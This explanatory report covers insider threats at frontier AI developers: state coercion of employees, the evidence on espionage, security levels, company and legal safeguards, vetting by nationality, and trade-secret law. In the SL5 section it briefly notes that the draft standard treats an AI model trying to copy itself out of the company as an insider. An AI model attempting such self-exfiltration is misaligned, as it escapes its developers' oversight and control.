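Some insiders steal information to make money, get a better job or build a company of their own. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a study of Chinese economic espionage, describes the simplest version, in which an employee resigns and takes the employer's information.

Some insiders work for a foreign state because it pays or threatens them. They can do more harm by keeping their jobs, since they can keep passing on new material or give someone else access. They can be hard to tell from ordinary thieves. In 2008 China launched the Thousand Talents Program to attract scientists and their research. According to Tromblay, it asked one applicant, Yu Long, to support an application with documents from Long's job at the American company United Technologies. An applicant who complies may think of this as applying for a job, even though it gives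 the state the documents.

Some insider risk comes from careless staff who mean no harm. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the consultancy Gladstone AI had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone's Jeremie and Edouard Harris also encountered loose talk first-hand, and write in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that they were receiving updates on companies' unpublished training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence (information gathered through people) as the top threat to algorithmic secrets, and worried particularly about staff who let things slip in casual conversation and conference talks.

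An insider may also disclose information for reasons of conscience. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Outsiders can rarely judge these cases because employer and employee describe the disclosure so differently. An employee who warns a regulator about a real danger may be doing what the law encourages, but monitoring that catches thieves will also catch that employee. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said laboratories were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

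### How a state puts pressure on an employee

Harris and Harris describe, based on what intelligence professionals told them, how Chinese officials escalate pressure on an employee. A relative in China may first lose access to health care or a career opportunity. Officials may later seize the employee's property, imprison relatives or intimidate the employee in the United States.

Their most vivid example is a power cut at Berkeley, when Chinese students in a dormitory reportedly panicked because they could not make their scheduled check-ins. They feared reprisals, such as a mother not receiving her insulin. The story is several steps removed from the students. The authors heard it from a former national security executive, whose information came from a counterintelligence office that had spoken to the dormitory's resident assistant. It also concerns students in general, not AI researchers.

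Governments can use money to attract or threaten employees. Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space, while someone who owns a flat in China can lose it. Travel to China also puts employees within reach of the authorities. Officials summoned two founders of Manus from Singapore to Beijing and then barred them from leaving.

Harris and Harris write that the pressure also falls on some US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or financial ties to the mainland. Several former defence and intelligence officers told them that Chinese intelligence selects targets by ethnicity more than nationality, although public sources tend to emphasise nationality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction, which can work on employees of any ancestry, including those who have never been to China. Harris and Harris also think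 that other powers have probably penetrated the laboratories.

An employee whose parents have received a threat has not necessarily given in to it. They may be the first person able to warn the company, but only if they can report the threat without expecting to lose their job.

### What is known, and what people infer

Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley cited the Google conviction in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They wrote that the Justice Department had found the convicted man was motivated by Chinese policies encouraging an AI industry.

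Tromblay adds cases from other industries, including those of Xiaoqing Zheng at General Electric and Xiaorong You at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical. He also cites a 2019 New York Times report that 600 recruits of the Thousand Talents programme worked for US companies. The cases show that state programmes have drawn in corporate insiders, but the figure of 600 is a count of recruits and does not measure how many of them stole anything.

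The senators also relied on an unnamed "April 2025 report" whose date and claims match *America's Superintelligence Project*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* identifies the report's authors as brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on the security implications of AI. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special-forces operators, and researchers and executives at leading AI laboratories. They also visited data centres. They do not name the people they quote on espionage, and they redacted parts of the text.

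Their best-known conclusion is a judgement that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). A former defence official with counterintelligence experience gave them a similar assessment. They go further and advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of every US laboratory and has passed them all to its leading AI companies. In a footnote they name likely recipients but acknowledge that they have no specific information about which companies these would be.

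Some interviewees gave specific accounts as well as opinions. A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and then university students there. These cases would be direct evidence of theft, but no one outside the government can check them, and the official's account leaves open whether an insider or a hacker was responsible. A former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that, in his assessment, would have let any employee remove model weights undetected, and said it had gone unaddressed for months. His account shows that theft was possible, but not that it occurred. Several researchers said that security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

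The more than 100 interviews are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts, because the interviewees were not chosen at random and people in a small industry hear the same rumours. The claims have also gained authority through repetition. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) treats the report as documenting the laboratories' weaknesses and calls Chinese espionage "an active siege". The only insider case at an AI company that Arnold or the senators add is the Google case.

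The House Intelligence Committee heard similar warnings on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats in the 25 years since the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Both men are well placed to judge where a foreign service would look, but Defense One's account names no confirmed insider at an AI laboratory.

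Undetected cases make any estimate of the total very uncertain. One known case suggests about two insiders in total if investigators catch half of them, but about a hundred if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody knows the detection rate, and it must differ by type of theft, because copying a large file leaves traces that a conversation does not.

For the same reason, a company that finds no spies may have learned very little. Suppose its managers think there is a 50 percent chance that an employee is passing on ideas, and their checks would catch such a person one time in ten. After a clean check, they should still put the chance at about 47 percent. If they also start with a 50 percent chance that an employee is copying weights, and their checks would catch that person nine times in ten, a clean result should lower the chance to about 9 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show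 why a developer can be fairly confident that nobody is copying its weights while knowing little about whether anyone is passing on its ideas.

Tromblay gives an example from hacking. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become stealthier, and later indictments showed that the hacking had continued. But Segal's caution has limits, because if people treat both finding spies and failing to find any as signs of penetration, no evidence could change their minds.

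The evidence supports planning for insider threats, including state-backed ones, but does not establish how many there are. The companies could provide better figures. The senators asked them how many people have privileged access to model weights, how that number has changed and how each company detects insider threats. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives 20 May as the deadline for replies, while Banks's office gives 26 May.

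### Safeguards inside the company

RAND advised developers in 2024 to reduce the number of people who can access model weights. This helps against all four kinds of insider because it leaves fewer people to bribe, threaten or trick. Many researchers can do their work by sending requests to a model without being able to copy it. But the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' own laptops, which only the lowest of RAND's benchmarks allows.

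When sensitive operations, such as moving a copy of the weights, require approval by two people, nobody can carry them out alone. This can also protect staff, because an employee who cannot copy the weights alone is less useful to threaten and can truthfully say so. Companies can rotate the approvers to make collusion less likely. The extra approval slows urgent work, so it suits rare and dangerous operations better than everyday research.

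Compartments limit each researcher to the ideas their own project requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, since it means an idea is stored in fewer places and fewer people know all of it. They warn that a company's own AI tools can undermine compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal restricted material to someone who isn't allowed to open the file, so the limits have to apply to the assistant as well as its user.

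Logging records who opened which files and, if the company follows Khawam and Schnabel's advice, what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. Logs deter theft and help investigators afterwards, but usually do not stop the first leak. They also intrude on privacy. According to US government guidance on insider-threat programmes, some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues. But an employee with a justified safety complaint may look disgruntled too, and a company that monitors for grievances could single out its whistleblowers.

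When someone leaves, the company can close their accounts, collect their devices, review what they recently copied and remind them of their continuing duties. These steps recover files that an honest employee forgot about and may catch a thief, but they cannot erase what the person remembers.

### RAND's security levels

Developers and policymakers often describe security using a scale from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues' 2024 RAND report on model weights. Each higher level corresponds to a more capable attacker.

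| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
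| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders are at level 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against organised criminals. That level fits a disgruntled researcher acting alone. If an intelligence service recruits the same researcher, the attack has a state's money and expertise behind it and belongs at level 4 or 5. A developer can therefore meet level 3 and still be unprepared for an insider recruited by an intelligence service, the kind that worries Congress most.

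Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security scale from model weights to ideas. At level 3, they add a formal insider-threat programme, data classification and separate network segments. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company may need government help to arrange some of these measures. RAND is also more cautious about what the top level can achieve. It says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the corresponding attacker, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of that attacker's operations.

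The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. It wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of these requirements. It would require developers to keep the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, with a physical limit on outgoing data that would make it hard to remove a large file even if other defences failed. Operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most closely vetted group of staff.

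The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at the lowest two levels sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At the third level, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fourth they must also give notice of travel. Staff at the fifth level, who have custody of the model weights, also accept restrictions after they leave. The company would repeat its screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.

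Thiergart and colleagues concede that vetting by private companies is inherently limited and may not be enough against the states they are concerned about. They also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it to later versions.

No developer has yet committed to the draft. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents. The team is now building mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, an AI research training programme. Companies currently have little else to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not define model weights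 as critical data, so laboratories either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise.

### What developers have promised and what the law requires

In May 2025, Anthropic put a security standard into effect for a model that it thought might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The measures included two-person approval for access to the model's weights and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. But the standard was not meant to stop insiders compromised by a state or "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covered people who had or could request access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees whom a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the exclusion shows what the company claimed in 2025 and may not reflect what it can stop now.

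The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels. For models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends roughly level 2, one level below where the scale starts to cover insiders. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate it.

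The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking. It describes the controls in general terms, such as giving people only the access they need, and has no equivalent of Anthropic's list of excluded insiders, so an outsider cannot easily tell which employees OpenAI believed it could stop.

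California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The law lets the company choose its safeguards, so following a weak plan may be enough to comply. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights, by an insider or anyone else, counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

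SB 53 also protects some insiders who disclose information for reasons of conscience. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling the authorities, or a suitable person in the company, that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection does not cover every employee, or someone who gives documents to a newspaper.

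The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories must plan for insider threats. They should run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights and train staff to recognise insider threats, or take other measures that achieve the same goals. Under the code, companies also should not retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities.

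US Senator Jim Banks has worked on a provision in the annual defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. These reports could give officials their first systematic count of such threats. But the count could be a poor measure of espionage, because a "potential" threat might be little more than a colleague's suspicion.

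### Why files are easier to protect than ideas

The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the company limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Copying the model out would take more than 11 days of continuous transfer, which gives the company time to notice. People can pass on ideas much faster. Harris and Harris write that experts can share algorithmic secrets worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation.

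Weights are also useful to a company even if almost nobody can copy them, whereas an idea is useful only to people who know it. A new training method may need dozens of engineers to make it work, and each of them could leak it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 if it judges that adversaries are more likely to target the weights. They also expect that, at the top two levels, protecting ideas would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights, because it means restricting how people talk, travel and work together.

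Harris and Harris want much tighter security, but they warn that a laboratory could lose its lead anyway if these restrictions slow its researchers too much. They propose investing in tools that make secure work more convenient.

Compartments have a further drawback for safety work. If one team discovers a way past a model's safeguards and keeps it within a small group, fewer people can leak it, but another team may release a model with the same weakness because nobody was allowed to tell them about it.

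## May a developer vet or exclude staff by nationality?

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask how many Chinese nationals they employ and how many of them have access to model weights. The senators also asked which roles, if any, each company considers too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold. According to Banks's office, the letters went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

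None of the nine appeared to have published its answers by early December. The closest thing to a public reply was Anthropic's statement to the Financial Times in November that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, repeats that statement and adds that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Neither company is quoted on how many Chinese nationals it employs or whether any job is closed to them.

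The companies have reasons to keep quiet. A company that named a job closed to Chinese nationals could be admitting to unlawful discrimination. Chinese nationals on staff are also hard to count, because they include green card holders, whom export law treats like US citizens. An employer knows the nationality of staff whose visas it sponsors, but a permanent resident can prove the right to work with documents that do not show nationality.

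### What US discrimination law forbids

The Immigration and Nationality Act (INA, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b) forbids most employers to reject or dismiss US citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because of their citizenship status. A researcher on an H-1B or O-1 visa is outside this protected group. According to Mondaq, export law uses the same definition of protected individuals.

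A permanent resident who does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible loses this protection, though export law still treats that person as a US person. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who wants to remain a Chinese citizen may well be in this position.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects visa holders too. It forbids discrimination by race or national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination, although it can be if its purpose or effect is to exclude people of a particular origin. Mondaq's *Guide to Complying With U.S. Export Control and Immigration and Anti-Discrimination Laws* is therefore too broad in saying that national origin typically includes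 citizenship. A rule against Chinese citizens alone would be harder to defend than a rule against all foreign citizens, since it singles out people from one country.

Title VII covers assignments as well as hiring. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee who challenges a transfer has to show only some harm, which need not be serious. A company that took a Chinese-born engineer off the team handling model weights could therefore face a claim even if her pay stayed the same.

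Visa holders in California may also have a claim for discrimination based on citizenship itself. Section 1981 of title 42, a civil rights law from the 1860s, gives everyone in the country an equal right to make contracts, and the Ninth Circuit has read it to cover discrimination against non-citizens.

Title VII has a national-security exception. An employer may turn away someone who has not met a security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. The usual example is a security clearance. Most jobs at frontier developers need no clearance, and a company's own fear of espionage does not count as a government requirement.

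### When an export rule justifies different treatment

When an employer needs a licence to share a technology with a particular person, export law requires only that the employer withhold the technology from that person until the licence is granted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains any hiring requirement. An employer cannot cite them as a reason to reserve a job for US citizens.

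Employers have misjudged what vetting the law allows often enough to attract enforcement. General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, according to Pickard's *DOJ Releases Employer Guidance to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination*. The settlement made the company stop requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment, The National Law Review reports. Later that year the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum because it misread export law. The department dropped the case in February 2025 under the new administration. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) describes continuing investigations of the same mistake, though it predates the new administration.

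An employer may ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status, since it cannot apply the export rules without knowing who is a foreign person. The Justice Department advises asking only people whose jobs involve controlled items, explaining why, and keeping the question separate from Form I-9, the check on permission to work. Workers choose which accepted documents to show for the I-9, so an employer that insists on a passport for that check may break the law even if its export analysis is correct.

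The table shows how these rules apply to two employees in San Francisco. It again uses gate-all-around transistor technology as its example of technology that a Chinese visa holder cannot see without a licence.

| Employer's decision | Chinese-born US permanent resident | Chinese citizen on an O-1 visa |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof of status before controlled chip work | Allowed | Allowed |
| Withhold gate-all-around technology | Export law gives no reason | Mandatory until a licence arrives |
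| Withhold ordinary training code | Export law gives no reason | Export law gives no reason |
| Reserve a chip job for US citizens | Generally unlawful unless a law, order or government contract requires it | Export law gives no reason; Title VII and section 1981 may apply |
| Block a model after a Commerce order covering foreign persons | Export law gives no reason | Mandatory while the order lasts |

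The Anthropic order of June 2026 belongs in the last row. While it was in force, discrimination law did not stop the company from locking out its foreign engineers.

### The same decision in London

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality as well as colour and ethnic or national origins, so a London office that closes a job to Chinese citizens directly discriminates by race. A good business reason normally does not justify direct race discrimination.

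Section 192 of the Act makes an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. A developer might rely on this for the few people who can copy the weights of a model with serious hacking abilities, but it would struggle to do so for a training method whose loss would mainly help a competitor. The Act also allows some nationality rules that Parliament or ministers have authorised, but an American regulation does not count as such authorisation.

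A London employer can therefore face conflicting legal demands. If a Chinese engineer in its office needs a US licence to see chip technology, US law bars the employer from showing it to her without one, but she may then have a discrimination claim in Britain. The State Department faced the same conflict over defence technology. In 2011 it added section 126.18 to the ITAR, which lets some foreign companies share technical data with employees of other nationalities without a separate licence.

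To use the exemption, the company must rely on a clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries that the ITAR restrict, such as China. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, list regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the employee might divert the technology. Nationality alone does not bar access. But the exemption is for companies abroad, so a developer in San Francisco that copies its method is still subject to the licence requirement for its own staff.

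### Who gets vetted, and how closely

Khawam and Schnabel want American developers to build such screening into a technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Under such a plan, a chip company might keep a controlled design in a locked folder, list the staff who may open it, and require a licence check before adding anyone to the list. These plans have worked for decades in industries where the sensitive material is a stable set of files. A developer also has to cover models that can generate new controlled information, so Khawam and Schnabel tie vetting to what a person can ask a model to do.

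They propose three levels of scrutiny. For most employees, the company would check immigration status and search government lists of restricted people and organisations. Employees who query unreleased models, or who run tests involving hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would also have their substantive contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and accept continuous vetting. The company could adapt SEAD-4 for this last group. US agencies use these criteria for security clearances, and they include foreign influence, foreign preference and money problems.

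| Access | Check | What it may reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Status and government lists | A person or past employer already on a list | Anyone whom no government has listed |
| Unreleased models and sensitive tests | Travel, contacts, business and financial ties | A second job, foreign pay, ties to officials | Hidden ties; pressure that starts after the review |
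| Moving weights or disabling safeguards | Questionnaire, clearance criteria, continuous vetting | Debts, false answers, changes over time | A careful recruit; someone with no foreign ties who acts for money or conviction |

The bottom tier is in tension with the Justice Department's advice, because checking everyone's status means asking many people whose jobs involve nothing controlled. A company could search the lists for every new employee but ask about status only where a licence might be needed.

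The middle tier could also be very large. Engineers at frontier developers use internal models for everyday work, so a literal reading would send most technical staff through a contacts review. It would make more sense to start from what the model can do with its safeguards off, and to review the people who can use it in that state.

A contacts review also affects people of some national origins more than others. Anyone with parents in Shanghai probably travels to China regularly and talks to Chinese nationals every week. If the reviewer treats those facts as disqualifying, the review becomes a nationality ban that also excludes naturalised Americans, and the company may have to defend it under Title VII because of its effect on people of Chinese origin. The useful questions are whether the employee has undisclosed foreign income, whether they work for a second organisation, and whether an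 official has asked them for information. The company should ask everyone in the role these questions, including staff born in the US.

### Must the company tell the employee?

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers reports that an outside agency compiles on a person's character, reputation or way of life. An employer that orders one must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose 2430 Group works against economic espionage, says that the law in effect prevents counterintelligence assessments because it lets candidates request copies, which they should not see.

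That overstates the obstacle. ICRAA forbids none of the questions needed for a contacts review, and its main duties concern outside agencies, so a company's own staff can interview an employee and study its access logs. The Act also drops the notice and consent requirements when an employer commissions a report because it suspects misconduct. Lyons has a stronger case on routine checks that draw on intelligence sources, since a foreign service could learn how much investigators know from the employee's copy of the report. But the right to a copy also protects employees from mistakes. A search of foreign records can easily confuse two people with the same name, and only the employee may be able to spot the error.

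Lyons asks Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel would override it only for defined sensitive AI roles. They also describe an alternative in which the government holds the sensitive information and gives the company only a recommendation about access.

The legal basis for such help already exists. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, a deadline that fell on 3 October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the agencies do not have to offer it and no company has to accept it.

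Outsiders cannot easily judge the results, because the memorandum does not require the agencies to publish their agreements. In July, Defense One reported that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum research. A proposed amendment from June on the House Rules Committee's website would have the government write risk-based guidance on vetting and insider threats for AI contractors, but contractors would not have to follow the guidance.

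Government vetting also has a drawback for employees. If an agency advises a company against giving someone access and will not say why, the company has little choice but to comply, and the employee cannot answer an accusation they have never seen. People refused a US security clearance can usually appeal. A private-sector employee refused access on secret advice would need a similar option, such as a reviewer with clearance who can examine the evidence on their behalf.

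### The case for nationality limits

Vetting examines a person's past, so it can't detect coercion that begins later. An engineer who answers honestly and has a clean record may get a call next month threatening her father's job. Lyons writes that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under the 2017 National Intelligence Law if they refuse government requests, and he lists family pressure and exit bans as other means of coercion. A company that denies Chinese citizens access to the weights doesn't need to detect such coercion.

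The possible losses are also unequal, because a company cannot take back stolen weights. If only 30 people can copy them, closing those jobs to Chinese citizens affects few careers, while one vetting failure could cost billions of dollars and give a hostile actor a dangerous tool.

Governments accept this reasoning for their own secrets. The United States generally reserves security clearances for citizens, however trustworthy a foreign applicant may be. Feith argues in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that much of the country's most sensitive technology was once held in government laboratories and classified programmes, but that private companies now hold an extraordinary share of it. Feith is discussing where counterintelligence agencies should work, not whom companies should hire, but it is fair to ask why the personnel rules for access to a model that the government considers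 dangerous should be weaker than those for access to a classified report about it.

### The case for judging conduct and contacts

A limit on Chinese nationals would not have covered the suspect in the recent OpenAI case, who is a Saudi national. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced in October that the OpenAI engineer had been charged with intercepting oral communications. Security staff had found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used for leadership meetings and government briefings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

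Prosecutors also say the engineer photographed confidential files and uploaded others to Dropbox, and they allege ties to the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). No court has convicted him, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

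If the allegations are true, a ban on Chinese staff would have been irrelevant. A contacts review might have uncovered the alleged ties, but only if it included Saudi Arabia, which is not among the countries that the ITAR's screening rule targets. A search of the room found the device, and would have done so regardless of who planted it.

The case of the convicted former Google employee better supports the other side, since he was a Chinese national and a nationality limit could have kept him away from the chip designs he stole. A review of outside interests might also have caught him, since Lyons notes that he openly pitched the stolen designs to investors in China as his own company's selling point. A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, so the review would have had to continue throughout his employment.

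Nationality limits also fail against people who lie about who they are. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors it has been, and expects to remain, a target of applicants with false identities. An agent who can invent a work history can claim an acceptable nationality too. Naturalised citizens with relatives in China also face much the same threats as Chinese citizens, so a company that applied the coercion argument consistently would have to exclude people by family origin, which Title VII forbids.

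Judging staff by their conduct also produces errors. Suppose 100 employees have sensitive access and one works for a foreign intelligence service. A review has a 50% chance of flagging the spy and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. It would flag about ten people on average, and a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of being the spy. These numbers are invented, but real spies are rare enough that most suspicion will fall on innocent people. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation and closer checks before anyone loses a job. The US government's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, showed how much distrust can follow when scientists think they are suspects because of their origins.

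Losing recruits harms security as well as business, because the people who build safeguards come from the same pool. Khawam and Schnabel cite a survey in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Lyons wants far tougher action against espionage but says it should target the party-state, not Chinese people. He proposes protecting researchers from prosecution if they report that Beijing is pressing them to spy.

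The strongest argument for a nationality limit is that vetting cannot show who will later be coerced. This argument applies best to the few people who can copy model weights, but requiring two people to approve any copying already reduces that risk, whatever the employee's nationality. A limit would add the most protection where such controls are missing or easy to bypass. A company that used nationality limits to protect ideas as well would have to exclude Chinese citizens from most of its research.

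If a government concludes that some jobs need a citizenship rule anyway, it can impose one by law. The INA and Title VII both allow requirements imposed by the government, and affected employees would at least know which jobs were closed to them before they applied. A developer that quietly adopts the same rule on its own cannot rely on those exceptions and gives employees no such notice.

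## What can trade-secret and contract law do once an employee leaves?

Vetting and access limits stop working when an employee resigns. The former employer then has to rely on trade-secret law and any contracts the employee signed. Courts can punish someone who took files and can order a rival not to use them, but they rarely stop a former employee from working elsewhere with the knowledge gained on the job.

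### What the owner has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets a company sue in US federal court when someone misappropriates its trade secret. The company must show that it owned the secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. Misappropriation means using or disclosing the secret without consent, or acquiring it by improper means such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. A new employer that receives the secret is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained or passed it on improperly.

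Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful. AI laboratories often work on the same problems at the same time, so a case may depend on which side must prove where an idea came from. In July 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel overturned Comet Technologies' $40 million verdict against XP Power, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully. A developer suing in California must therefore be ready to show that others could not easily have worked out its training method.

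A company that wins a claim under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, plus up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The court can also forbid use of the secret, but the DTSA does not let the court bar a person from taking a new job. Any conditions the court places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

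The hardest part is distinguishing trade secrets, which can include memorised information, from general skill. The exact settings of a training run can be a secret, but the ability to tell from a graph that a run is about to fail is a skill. Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. A list of failed experiments can be a trade secret, but a researcher who just avoids proposing those experiments to a new employer leaves no evidence for the former employer to find.

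English courts draw the line slightly differently. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that employees must keep some information confidential during their employment but may use it afterwards, once it has become part of their own skill and knowledge. Only trade secrets and similarly sensitive information stay protected after the employment ends.

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that is not a trade secret, such as a hazardous finding with no commercial value. But breach of contract is normally a civil matter, so a former employee who reveals such a finding may owe damages without having committed a trade-secret crime.

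### Theft and economic espionage

Two federal crimes cover stolen trade secrets. Under one of them, section 1832 of title 18, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years per count.

Under section 1831, which covers economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A private company in Shanghai does not meet this definition merely because it is Chinese. Prosecutors do not have to show injury to the owner or any economic benefit. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

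The foreign government also does not have to be involved in the theft, so an employee can commit the crime without ever meeting a foreign official. Before his trial, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding argued that no state had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Courthouse News reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found the statute does not require state sponsorship or coordination, despite the word "espionage" in its title.

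### The Google case

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The copying began in 2022. Because he was a permanent resident by then, the deemed-export rule did not apply to him, and Google had no reason under export law to restrict what he saw.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, a Google engineer moved confidential files from the company's network to a personal cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors gave a much higher total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI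 secrets case*. The secrets concerned how to build and run the machines that train models, and the charges did not involve model weights.

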